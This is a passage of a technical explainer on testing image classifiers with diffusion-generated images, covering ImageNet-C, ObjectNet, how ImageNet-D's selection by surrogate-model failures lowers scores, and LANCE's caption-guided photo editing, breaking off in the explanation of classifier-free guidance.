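# Testing image classifiers with generated images

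## Why test images are generated, and what an accuracy drop can mean

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "bench", "teapot" or "tabby cat". Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model ranks the correct class first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the model's five highest-ranked. Researchers normally measure accuracy on held-out photographs, which come from the same collection as the training images but are not used in training.

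Because the training and test sets come from the same source, they share the same biases. ImageNet mostly shows objects against typical backgrounds and in few poses, so a classifier can score well by relying on things that tend to appear with the object. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested this by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and training models on the backgrounds alone. Those models still classified 40–50% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) found something similar in ordinary ImageNet models without retraining them. After the object was erased from each photograph and an inpainting model filled the hole, six classifiers still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000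 classes. Some of that accuracy may come from the inpainting. *Noise or Signal* avoided learned inpainting because such a model might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested or used on. Nuisances are the properties that shift without changing the correct class. Researchers measure a nuisance's effect on a classifier by comparing accuracy on reference images with accuracy on images in which the nuisance has a new value. The difference, in percentage points, is the accuracy drop. The second set of images is hard to collect because the web has few photographs of, for example, benches in swimming pools.

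### Test images before diffusion models

One way is to pay people to take the photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) recruited 5,982 crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, guided by a box drawn over the phone's camera view. The researchers randomly assigned the room, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints, to break the usual link between these and the object's class. They kept 50,000 of 95,824 pictures, in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 classes, the accuracy of six ImageNet models published between 2012 and 2018 fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. Human annotators got around 95% right.

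The method is slow, and it only works for indoor objects that a person can safely pick up and turn. The accuracy drop is also hard to interpret. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ImageNet models trained on individual objects, whereas Barbu and colleagues did not isolate the object before testing, and that this alone might explain the drop. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the broader objection that the ObjectNet pictures come from a different source than ImageNet, so nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because of the pose or the change of source. Barbu and colleagues do have a partial answer, since most of the lost accuracy came back when they kept only the rooms, rotations and viewpoints on which a classifier did best. But they ranked these conditions separately for each class, using the classifier's own results. Each class has only about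 160 photographs spread over 50 rotations, so some rotations will look easy by luck.

Whatever its cause, the drop varies a good deal between models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *ImageNet-D* that ResNet-101, a standard classifier, scores 67.7% on ImageNet and 32.3% on ObjectNet. One version of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to score how well a picture matches a phrase, scores 68.0% and 54.9%.

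Changing existing photographs by computer is much cheaper. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. For each corruption, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 model. ResNet-50 averages 76.7% of AlexNet's errors, but this advantage comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. Corruption adds about as many errors to ResNet-50 as to AlexNet. Even snow and fog are only laid over the existing picture, so the object stays where it was and its label is seldom in doubt, but the method can't show the object in a new place.

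In ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from a random class. Rough edges and scraps of the old background can also reduce accuracy, so they made a control set in which each object went onto a different background from its own class. Five models trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the random-class set than on the control set. The same models had already lost 11 to 21 points between the original photographs and the control set, and for every model this first drop was the larger of the two. Without the control set, a reader would have attributed the whole loss of 19 to 35 points to the misleading background.

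Bersch and colleagues have since refined the method by grading how far the background is from the object. They calculate the distance between two classes from the weights of ten trained classifiers. As they pasted objects onto more distant backgrounds, all 35 models they tested lost accuracy steadily, by 9 to 19 points from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest. This range excludes the gap between the untouched photographs and the nearest composites, since rescaling and pasting may explain part of that gap. The decline is an average, and accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings. The result also depends on how distance is measured, since distances taken from a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve.

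Changing an object's texture takes a different technique, style transfer, an algorithm that repaints a photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting while mostly keeping its shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to make Stylized-ImageNet in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ImageNet but 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. The same architecture reached 79.0% when it was trained on the repainted images, so those images still hold enough information to recognise most objects. A separate experiment used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50's matched the texture 78% of the time, while people's matched the shape 96% of the time. Style transfer gives no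 control over where the object is, and its results look like paintings, so the drop to 16.4% reflects both the loss of texture and the unfamiliar look of the images.

Rendering objects from 3D models gives exact control over pose, but Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) note in *CNS-Bench* that it requires a 3D model for every class and that weather such as snow is very hard to render. Text-to-image generators avoid both problems, which explains much of the interest in diffusion models since 2022.

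### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. Training begins with a real image x₀, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers. At step t a fixed procedure shrinks the previous image slightly and adds Gaussian noise with variance βₜ, a small number set in advance. The steps collapse into one formula:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

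Here ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t, which falls from near 1 towards 0. For example, when ᾱₜ is 0.25, the noisy image is half the original plus 0.87 times the noise. The image is practically all noise by the last step T.

A neural network then receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the ε that went in. To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise and works backwards from T to 0. At each step the network gives its prediction ε̂, and the program draws the next, slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian distribution with this mean:

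(xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √(1 − βₜ)

Each denoising step removes a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise. At any step, rearranging the noising formula also gives a guess at the finished picture, x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ. Editing methods use this guess to steer the picture before it is complete. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind several of the benchmarks in later sections, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

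A text encoder turns each word of the prompt (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) into a vector, and at every step the noise-predicting network mixes these vectors into its representation of the image through cross-attention. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) describes this operation. Each position in the image supplies a query vector, and each word supplies a key and a value. With the queries as rows of Q and the keys as rows of K, the attention map is M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the weight of word j at position i, and each position receives the average of the values, weighted by its row of M. In a picture of a bear, the positions where the bear will appear put most weight on "bear".

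Changing one word of a prompt usually changes more than one thing in the picture, even with the same random seed, which fixes the starting noise. This is a problem for anyone who wants two pictures that differ in only one respect. In examples from Hertz and colleagues, adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape, and swapping the kind of cake in "lemon cake" gives a quite different composition. The layout is set in the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise. A new word changes the attention maps from the first step, so the two runs diverge before the layout is set. To prevent this, Hertz and colleagues record the attention maps from the original run and use them in the new run for some of the steps. If they are used for too many steps, the new picture may ignore the new word.

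Two measuring tools come up throughout the literature on generated test images. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase each into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match. Researchers test CLIP as a classifier by letting it pick the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a bench". They also use it as a filter, to throw out generated pictures that match their own class name poorly. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both through a fixed neural network, summarises each set of outputs by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

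FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that a set of generated images is closer to a set of real ones. When Li and colleagues resized objects in photographs, simply pasting the object in gave an FID of 50.64, and blending it in with a diffusion model gave 32.59. Because FID compares whole sets, a low value does not guarantee that any single image shows the right object.

### New pictures and edited photographs

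Studies that test classifiers with diffusion models follow one of two designs. In one, the researcher writes a prompt such as "a bench in the swimming pool", generates a picture from noise and takes the label from the prompt. This method can easily combine any class with any setting. But the picture has no original to compare it with, so the accuracy drop is a difference between two sets of unrelated images, and its size depends heavily on the choice of reference set. ImageNet images differ from the pool pictures both in setting and in being real photographs. Pictures that the same generator makes from the plain prompt "a bench" are a closer match.

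The other design edits a labelled photograph to try to produce a counterfactual image, in which one property has changed and the rest has stayed the same. Each photograph serves as the reference for its own edited version. Researchers can also pass the photograph through the generator without asking for an edit. This reconstruction control measures the harm that the generator does by itself. The design allows a narrower range of images because each edit has to fit the photograph. It also depends on the generator leaving everything else unchanged, and Hertz and colleagues' cake images show how much else can change when the method doesn't prevent it.

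### Four causes of an accuracy drop

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier recognises the bench in 80 of 100 park photographs and in 50 of 100 generated pictures of a bench in a swimming pool. Accuracy has dropped by 30 points. (The scene is less far-fetched than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues show a generated bench in a pool that one version of CLIP classified as swimming trunks.)

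The accuracy drop may come from the intended change, which is the effect the test is designed to measure. The classifier may have learned to recognize benches partly from the grass and gravel around them. A background of water lacks those cues and may contain cues for other classes.

A confounding shift can cause the same drop in accuracy. Because the generator learned from pictures of pools, asking it for a pool may also turn the bench into blue plastic, submerge it up to its seat or hide it behind swimmers. The classifier might misclassify a blue plastic bench even in a park. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not remove all such confounders, which they attribute to biases in CLIP's training data.

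Accuracy can also drop because some labels are wrong. An image generated from the prompt "bench" is labeled "bench", but it may show a sun lounger or an empty pool instead. The classifier is then right not to answer "bench", but the test counts an error. Such a picture is called an out-of-class image.

Finally, the generator introduces artifacts. The bench's slats merge, surfaces come out too smooth, and the decoder adds faint patterns. A classifier trained only on photographs may misclassify the image because of these artifacts, wherever the bench is.

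Two further checks can estimate how much of the 30-point drop comes from wrong labels and how much from the generator. Suppose people look through the pool pictures and find ten without a bench, all of which the classifier got wrong. Without those ten, the score is 50 out of 90, or 55.6%, so wrong labels account for 5.6 points of the drop. Suppose the same generator then makes 100 pictures of benches in parks, people confirm that every one shows a bench, and the classifier recognises 72. The generator accounts for the 8 points between 80% and 72%, provided that its parks resemble the photographed ones and that it draws benches no worse in water than on grass.

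That leaves 16.4 points for the pool and everything that came with it. No single control can separate their effects, because the list of possible confounders is endless, so researchers have to check the ones they suspect. Suppose the bench is half under water in 45 of the 90 valid pictures, and the classifier gets 20 of these right, compared with 30 of the 45 in which the whole bench is visible. Its accuracy on the fully visible benches is 66.7%, only 5.3 points below its accuracy on the generated parks. In this example, most of the 16.4-point drop came from hiding half the bench. That is a confounder for a researcher studying backgrounds, who would leave out the half-submerged benches, but an engineer with a camera above a real pool would keep them in.

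## Images made from prompts and selected because models fail on them: ImageNet-D

In the swimming-pool example, every valid picture counted towards the score. For ImageNet-D, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2024, Zhang and colleagues generated a large pool of pictures from prompts, ran four classifiers on it and kept only the pictures that all four got wrong. Models not used in the selection scored as low as 7% on the remaining pictures, and the abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 60%. The main difficulty in interpreting these results is telling how much of the loss comes from the unusual backgrounds and materials and how much from the selection.

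### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 pictures

Zhang and colleagues started from the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, such as backpack, bench and ladle. For nuisances, they took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, an existing image collection with labels for scenes, textures and materials. Pairing every class with every nuisance gives 61,811 combinations, 86% of which involve a background.

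Each kind of nuisance has its own prompt template. The background template is "A [category] in the [background]", as in "A backpack in the wheat field". The texture template is "A [texture] [category]", as in "A knitted backpack", and the material template is "A [category] made of [material]", as in "A backpack made of leather". Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images from these prompts. Each prompt specifies only one nuisance, so the knitted backpack could appear in any setting.

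Zhang and colleagues then looked for the hard pictures using four surrogate models, which are known classifiers that stand in for the unknown models a benchmark will later test. Three were versions of CLIP: one with a ViT-L/14 image encoder, one with the same encoder but larger input images (336 pixels a side), and one with a ResNet-50 encoder. The fourth was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts an image into small squares and relates them through attention. In a name like ViT-L/14, the letter gives the network's size (L for large, B for base) and the number gives the width of a square in pixels.

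The benchmark was drawn from the shared failures of these four models, meaning pictures that several of them misclassify. Human annotators then removed pictures that did not show the labelled object. That left 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 have unusual backgrounds, 498 unusual textures and 573 unusual materials. Pictures with unusual backgrounds therefore carry 78% of the weight in a model's overall score. The pictures are also spread very unevenly across the 61,811 combinations, at least 92% of which have no picture in the set.

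Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the pool. For a later experiment, they used 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. If those came from the same pool, the benchmark is at most about 4% of it. Without the pool's exact size, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 4,835 failures.

ImageNet-D chose the number of surrogate models by experiment. It built test sets from the shared failures of one to eight surrogates and ran three other models on each set. These were CLIP ViT-B/16 and two language models that accept a picture along with a question, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. All three became less accurate as the number of surrogates grew, but the decline slowed after four.

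### The scores

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models on the finished set. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for five of them. ResNet-101 and the plain ViT-B/16 are ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Backgrounds | Textures | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 12.64 | 12.38 | 13.65 | 13.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14 | 12.00 | 10.49 | 16.87 | 17.63 |
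| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 21.90 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 49.65 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.96 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 |

The "up to 60%" drop in the abstract is the result for ViT-B/16, which lost 60.14 percentage points. ResNet-101 lost 55.02 points and CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 46.05. According to the main text, every model lost at least 16 points, but the appendix lists a loss of 13.93 points for one version of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA.

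Zhang and colleagues also point out that models score lower on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet, although each ObjectNet photograph varies several things at once and each ImageNet-D prompt varies one. But only ImageNet-D's images were selected because classifiers failed on them, so the comparison mixes the effect of the nuisances with the effect of selection.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. A limited search in October 2026 found no ImageNet-D scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Searches for newer results may also turn up an unrelated dataset that Rusak and colleagues (2022) had already named *ImageNet-D*. That dataset sorts its images into six domains such as painting, clip art and sketch.

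### How selection lowers the score

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the pool before selection for only one model, CLIP ViT-L/14. It recognised 95.79% of the pictures with unusual backgrounds, 94.02% of those with unusual textures and 93.75% of those with unusual materials, each about 20 points above its score of 74.64% on the photographs in ImageNet. It must score zero on ImageNet-D itself, since the selection kept only pictures that it got wrong.

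The 20-point advantage needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues do not say which classes the ImageNet score covers. It may cover only a subset, since a standard ResNet-50 has an ImageNet-C score of 81.74 in their table of training methods, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich reported 76.7 across all 1,000 classes. A different set of trained weights could also explain that gap. It is also unclear how many class names CLIP chose from in each test. If it chose among 113 names for the generated pictures and 1,000 for the photographs, that alone would have made the photographs harder. Generated pictures may also be easier because a short prompt tends to produce one large object in the middle of the frame.

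Even so, this model classifies around 95% of the pool correctly, which suggests that unusual backgrounds and materials seldom make it fail. The benchmark collects cases from the roughly 5% that it misclassifies.

It is less obvious why the selection should also produce low scores for models that took no part in it. Imagine two models that each get 95% of a pool of 10,000 pictures right, so that each fails on 500. A researcher collects the 500 failures of model A and tests model B on them. If the errors are independent, B fails on 5% of these pictures, as it would on any others, and scores 95%. Now suppose the errors are correlated, and 400 of A's 500 failures are also failures of B. Then B scores 20%. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 95% in both cases. In general,

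B's accuracy on A's failures = 1 − P(both fail) / P(A fails)

If the errors are independent, the probability that both models fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and in the correlated case it is 0.04. B's score on the selected pictures therefore depends on how many of A's errors B shares. A reader who saw only the 20% score might conclude that B can hardly recognise anything in the pool.

Extending the example shows why adding surrogates makes the test harder, but only up to a point. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pictures are hard, and every model fails on 62% of them. Every model also fails on 2% of the other 9,500, and the models' errors are otherwise independent. Each model still fails on 500 pictures, 310 hard and 190 easy. A new model correctly classifies 61% of the pictures that one surrogate fails on. With two surrogates, the shared failures are about 192 hard pictures and 4 easy ones, and the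 new model's score falls to 39%. With four, nearly all the shared failures are hard pictures and the score is 38%, so further surrogates make almost no difference. The decline that Zhang and colleagues measured slowed in a similar way, which would be expected if their first few surrogates had already removed most of the pictures that only one or two models find difficult.

Zhang and colleagues ran a control for another purpose that gives the best evidence of how much selection lowers scores. They applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those on which the surrogates failed. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on these photographs, about half its score on ImageNet-D. LLaVA scored 41.43% and MiniGPT-4 65.22%, also below their ImageNet-D results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated pictures are about as good as photographs at exposing the failures of new models.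 But selection also lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's score from 67.95% to 11.09%, a loss of 57 points, with no change of background, texture or material. The 46-point drop on ImageNet-D is therefore weak evidence about the effect of these nuisances.

This control is probably too harsh. Zhang and colleagues do not describe any human check of the selected photographs, and some ImageNet labels are wrong or ambiguous. Photographs with those labels end up among the shared failures because every good model appears to get them wrong. With correctly labelled photographs, the loss might be well below 57 points, but it would have to be far smaller before we could attribute the ImageNet-D drop mainly to the nuisances.

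One surrogate is an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which should score zero on the selected pictures, but the baseline ResNet-50 in the table of training methods scores 10.22%. This difference is unexplained. The baseline may be a second ResNet-50 with different trained weights, in which case even a near-copy of a surrogate gets about a tenth of the pictures right.

### Relatives of the surrogates

Researchers on language models had studied this kind of selection before ImageNet-D. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language test sets, once with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal representations of random parts of the training data, then applied them to its representations of the test items. They deleted the test items that these classifiers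 mostly got right and repeated the process on the rest. They then tested separately trained models on the remaining items.

On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about a third. When scores are this close together, a few items can move a model several places in the ranking, and the order of the models changed with the choice of filter. Scores also fell more for models that shared a pretrained base with the filtering model.

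Accuracies are also crowded together on ImageNet-D, where the 17 ordinary ImageNet classifiers range only from 7.43% to 14.40%, compared with 56.85% to 72.14% on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues report that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on ImageNet-D. This holds over the whole set of models, but there are many exceptions. For example, Wide ResNet-50 is 8 points more accurate than VGG16, an older network, on ImageNet but about 1 point less accurate on ImageNet-D. Wide ResNet-50 may be more easily misled by unusual settings, or it may share more errors with the ResNet-50 surrogate.

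The finding about related models matters most for CLIP, since three of the four surrogates are versions of it. CLIP ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP is 9 points ahead on ImageNet-D. If the selection put CLIP models at a disadvantage, as the findings of Phang and colleagues suggest, CLIP's real lead on unusual pictures is larger than 9 points. This comparison assumes that the list of possible classes was equally long for both models.

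The same bias affects a later comparison. In *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, a tutorial from the software company Voxel51, Sahota tested two models by having them choose among the benchmark's class names. AIMv2-large, an image encoder that Apple released in 2024, scored 41.92%, and CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07%. AIMv2 should do better anyway because it is larger, but unlike CLIP, it also did not have three related models among the surrogates. Zhang and colleagues report 21.61% for the same CLIP model, which shows that the set-up also affects the scores.

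### What the shared failures do show

The low scores are still informative. If CLIP ViT-B/16 made its errors independently of the surrogates, its accuracy on their shared failures would be close to its accuracy on the whole pool. Zhang and colleagues do not report its pool accuracy, but the larger CLIP model scored about 95%, and a closely related model with independent errors should do similarly well on the shared failures. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored only 21.90% on them. Many classifiers therefore fail on some of the same generated pictures, which people can recognise. Zhang and colleagues call such failures transferable and found them in models as different as VGG and MiniGPT-4.

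The models may fail together because they learned the same links between objects and backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They had CLIP find the ImageNet photographs most similar to pictures from ImageNet-D. In their examples, the photographs matched the picture's background, or showed an object that usually goes with that background, instead of matching the object in the picture. This fits the bench that CLIP mistook for swimming trunks. But the examples are few and come from a set of known CLIP failures, so they can't show how often the background causes the error.

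The other causes of an accuracy drop would also make models' errors coincide, because every model is tested with the same half-hidden bench, the same artifacts and the same wrong label. Models also share failures on real photographs. *ImageNet-X* annotates how ImageNet photographs differ from typical examples of their class, and in a study based on these annotations, models had similar types of failure regardless of their architecture or the size of their training set.

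To isolate the effect of the nuisances, one could put pictures from plain prompts such as "a bench" through the same selection. If all four surrogates failed on 1% of the plain pictures and 4% of those with unusual backgrounds, the backgrounds (and whatever came with them) would account for the 3-point difference. That figure is much smaller than 60, but it would show how much unusual backgrounds matter. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

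A hard test set is useful because a test on which a strong model already scores 95% leaves little room to measure improvement, and anyone studying the model's mistakes would have to look through about twenty pictures to find one. The failures of future models are unknown when a benchmark is built, so the shared failures of present models are a sensible substitute, and the experiment with one to eight surrogates confirms that these failures carry over. The method is also easy to extend to new classes and nuisances. Phang and colleagues criticize selection by model failure but do not reject it, and only ask researchers to keep its side effects in mind.

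Selecting images because models fail on them is easiest to justify when the aim is to find and fix errors. An engineer can look at the 4,835 pictures, see what went wrong and check whether the next model gets them right. A model that scores 60% on the set avoids many errors that four earlier classifiers shared. But the engineer can't tell from that score how often the model will fail when someone photographs a backpack in a wheat field. Zhang and colleagues had already generated the unselected pool, so they could have published every model's accuracy on it with little extra work, which would have been a large step towards estimating that failure rate.

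### Why LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 took an easier test

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 were tested differently from the other models in the table, so their seemingly far greater robustness is not directly comparable. They answer in free text and may describe an object correctly without using its ImageNet class name. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked them to identify the main object in the image by choosing between the correct class and the incorrect class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 had given the highest confidence.

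With two choices, guessing gives 50%. Suppose a model knows the answer for a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest. Its score is then

s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1

By this estimate, MiniGPT-4 could answer without guessing for 44% of ImageNet-D and 78% of ImageNet, assuming the ImageNet test used the same kind of question. This 34-point gap is about twice the reported drop of 16.81 points, because guessing between two choices halves the difference in accuracy. LLaVA's accuracy of 49.65% on ImageNet-D is no better than guessing.

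LLaVA's accuracy was 40.53% on textures and 36.28% on materials, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Each set contains about 500 pictures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that LLaVA processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14, and the wrong option was the class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had mistakenly chosen. This shared component also means that LLaVA is not really an unseen model, although it was not used directly to select the images.

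The way the wrong option is selected also makes the question harder on ImageNet-D than on ordinary photographs. CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly, so the wrong class it scores highest is usually its second choice there, while on ImageNet-D it is always its first. Part of the drop for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 may therefore come from the options rather than the pictures.

The multiple-choice format could instead raise the score of a model whose errors differ from CLIP's. Such a model might mistake the bench in the pool for a diving board, but because "diving board" is not an option, it only has to rule out swimming trunks to answer correctly. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that weak wrong options inflate the multiple-choice scores of multimodal models and that the test procedure strongly affects their accuracy. The order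 of the options can also matter. The template in Zhang and colleagues' paper puts the correct class first, and they mention no shuffling, so a model that tends to pick the first option would have benefited.

The two-choice scores can still be compared with each other, with some care. LLaVA-NeXT scored 64.76%, below the older LLaVA-1.5 at 71.95%, although LLaVA-NeXT does better on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet-D tests something different. But their appendix includes a second LLaVA-NeXT that uses the same language model as LLaVA-1.5 and scored 72.90%. The first version's lower score may therefore have more to do with its language model than with how well it recognises objects.

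### Attempts to raise the score

Zhang and colleagues also tested four known methods of making classifiers more robust, and none improved accuracy on ImageNet-D. Each method trains a ResNet-50 on altered images. Stylized-ImageNet provides repainted images, AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image, ANT adds noise chosen to be difficult for the classifier, and DeepAugment passes images through networks with distorted weights. All four methods reduced errors on ImageNet-C. DeepAugment did best, lowering the error score from 81.74 to 70.31. On ImageNet-D, the standard ResNet-50 classified 10.22% of images correctly, and the other four models classified between 8.75% and 10.09% correctly.

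Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not capture robustness to the changes they test. That may be right, since adding noise or blur to a picture has little in common with generating a leather backpack. But the way the pictures were selected makes an improvement hard to detect. The benchmark excludes any picture that the ResNet-50 surrogate got wrong but at least one CLIP surrogate got right. DeepAugment could therefore have corrected hundreds of ResNet-50's errors on the pool without raising its ImageNet-D score, if at least one CLIP surrogate classified each of those pictures correctly. The differences are small in any case, and the largest, for AugMix, is 71 pictures.

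Among models trained only on ImageNet, the newer architectures Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt were more accurate than ViT on ordinary photographs and unusual backgrounds, but slightly less accurate on textures and materials. More training data helped more consistently. A ConvNeXt first trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection with about 22,000 classes, did better on all three parts of the benchmark than one trained on ImageNet alone, with the largest gain on backgrounds.

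The largest improvement came from training on generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 ten further rounds of training on ImageNet plus 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. A second ResNet-18 received the same number of additional ImageNet photographs per class instead. The model trained with generated pictures scored 27.86% on ImageNet-D, and the one trained with more photographs scored 10.40%. On ObjectNet they scored 26.12% and 24.78%, but on ImageNet the model trained with generated pictures scored 3 points lower than the other.

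Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that varied generated pictures can make classifiers more robust, and the small gain on ObjectNet is some support. But the advantage was 17 points on ImageNet-D and only 1 point on ObjectNet, which suggests that most of what the classifier learned was specific to pictures like those in ImageNet-D. The extra training pictures came from the same generator as the benchmark and combined the same classes with the same nuisances. The classifier may have learned to recognise backpacks in wheat fields, or it may have got used to the look of Stable Diffusion's output. Additional training on pictures from the plain prompt "a backpack" would help to tell these apart. If that alone produced most of the 17 points, much of ResNet-18's trouble with ImageNet-D came from the generator's style rather than from the nuisances.

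## Photographs edited through their captions: LANCE

The pictures in ImageNet-D have no originals, so nobody can check whether a classifier would have recognised the same backpack on an ordinary floor. In *LANCE* (language-guided counterfactual images), Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) start from labelled photographs and try to change one thing in each. A captioning model describes the photograph in a sentence, a language model changes one element of the sentence, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match.

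The classifiers under test don't affect which images are kept, so their scores don't have the selection effect that makes ImageNet-D hard to interpret. The accuracy drops are also far smaller, between 4 and 8 percentage points. With drops this small, sampling error and minor editing flaws can change how a result should be interpreted.

### One photograph and its caption

BLIP-2, a captioning model, described one of the photographs as "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table". BLIP-2 also receives the class name, so the labelled object should appear in the caption. A version of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, then changes one element of the caption. The table shows edits to the puck caption and the approximate number of edits of each kind across all the photographs. "Domain" means the kind of image, such as a photograph or a painting.

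| Element | Example | Caption edits |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "hockey puck" becomes "lacrosse ball" | 6,200 |
| Object | "wooden table" becomes "marble table" | 4,800 |
| Adjective | "hockey puck" becomes "rustic hockey puck" | 7,100 |
| Domain | a photo becomes a 3D model | 3,400 |
| Background | "during a thunderstorm" is new | 14,100 |

Prabhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to edit captions, using about 600 examples they obtained by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to edit captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They used LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns only a correction AB to add to it. A and B are narrow matrices (here of rank 8) with far fewer entries than W. The researchers checked 500 of the resulting edits by hand and found that 89% had changed the right element.

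The first edit in the table would spoil the test, because replacing the puck with a lacrosse ball leaves an image labelled "hockey puck" that no longer shows one. To prevent this, a filter compares each edit with the class name using Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into vectors, and rejects edits too similar to it in meaning. It also rejects edits too similar to the words they replace, since those would change very little. The filter can miss cases where the class is only part of the object replaced. For example, it accepted a change from "typewriter" to "painting" for a photograph labelled "space bar".

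### Turning the photograph back into noise

The edit from a wooden to a marble table passes more easily, but Stable Diffusion still has to carry it out. The model makes images from noise, so it needs to start from noise that will produce this photograph. The sampling procedure described earlier adds fresh noise at every step, so its path can't be retraced. LANCE uses the method from *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023), which relies on DDIM sampling, a deterministic procedure.

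Write zₜ for the compressed image at step t. The network predicts the noise ε̂ in zₜ, and the program works out its guess ẑ₀ at the finished picture. It then mixes this guess with the same predicted noise, in the proportions that belong to the next, cleaner step:

zₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

DDIM inversion applies the same rule in the other direction. It starts from the photograph and moves to a noisier image each time:

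zₜ₊₁ = √ᾱₜ₊₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁) · ε̂

An exact reversal would need the network's prediction for zₜ₊₁, which the program has not computed yet, so the program uses the prediction for zₜ instead. LANCE takes 50 steps, and each adds only a slight error if the steps are small, because the two predictions are then nearly equal.

These errors become serious because of classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the caption's embedding C (the vectors from the text encoder) and one with the embedding ∅ of an empty text. The program combines them with a guidance scale w:

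ε̃ = w · ε̂(C) + (1 − w) · ε̂(∅)

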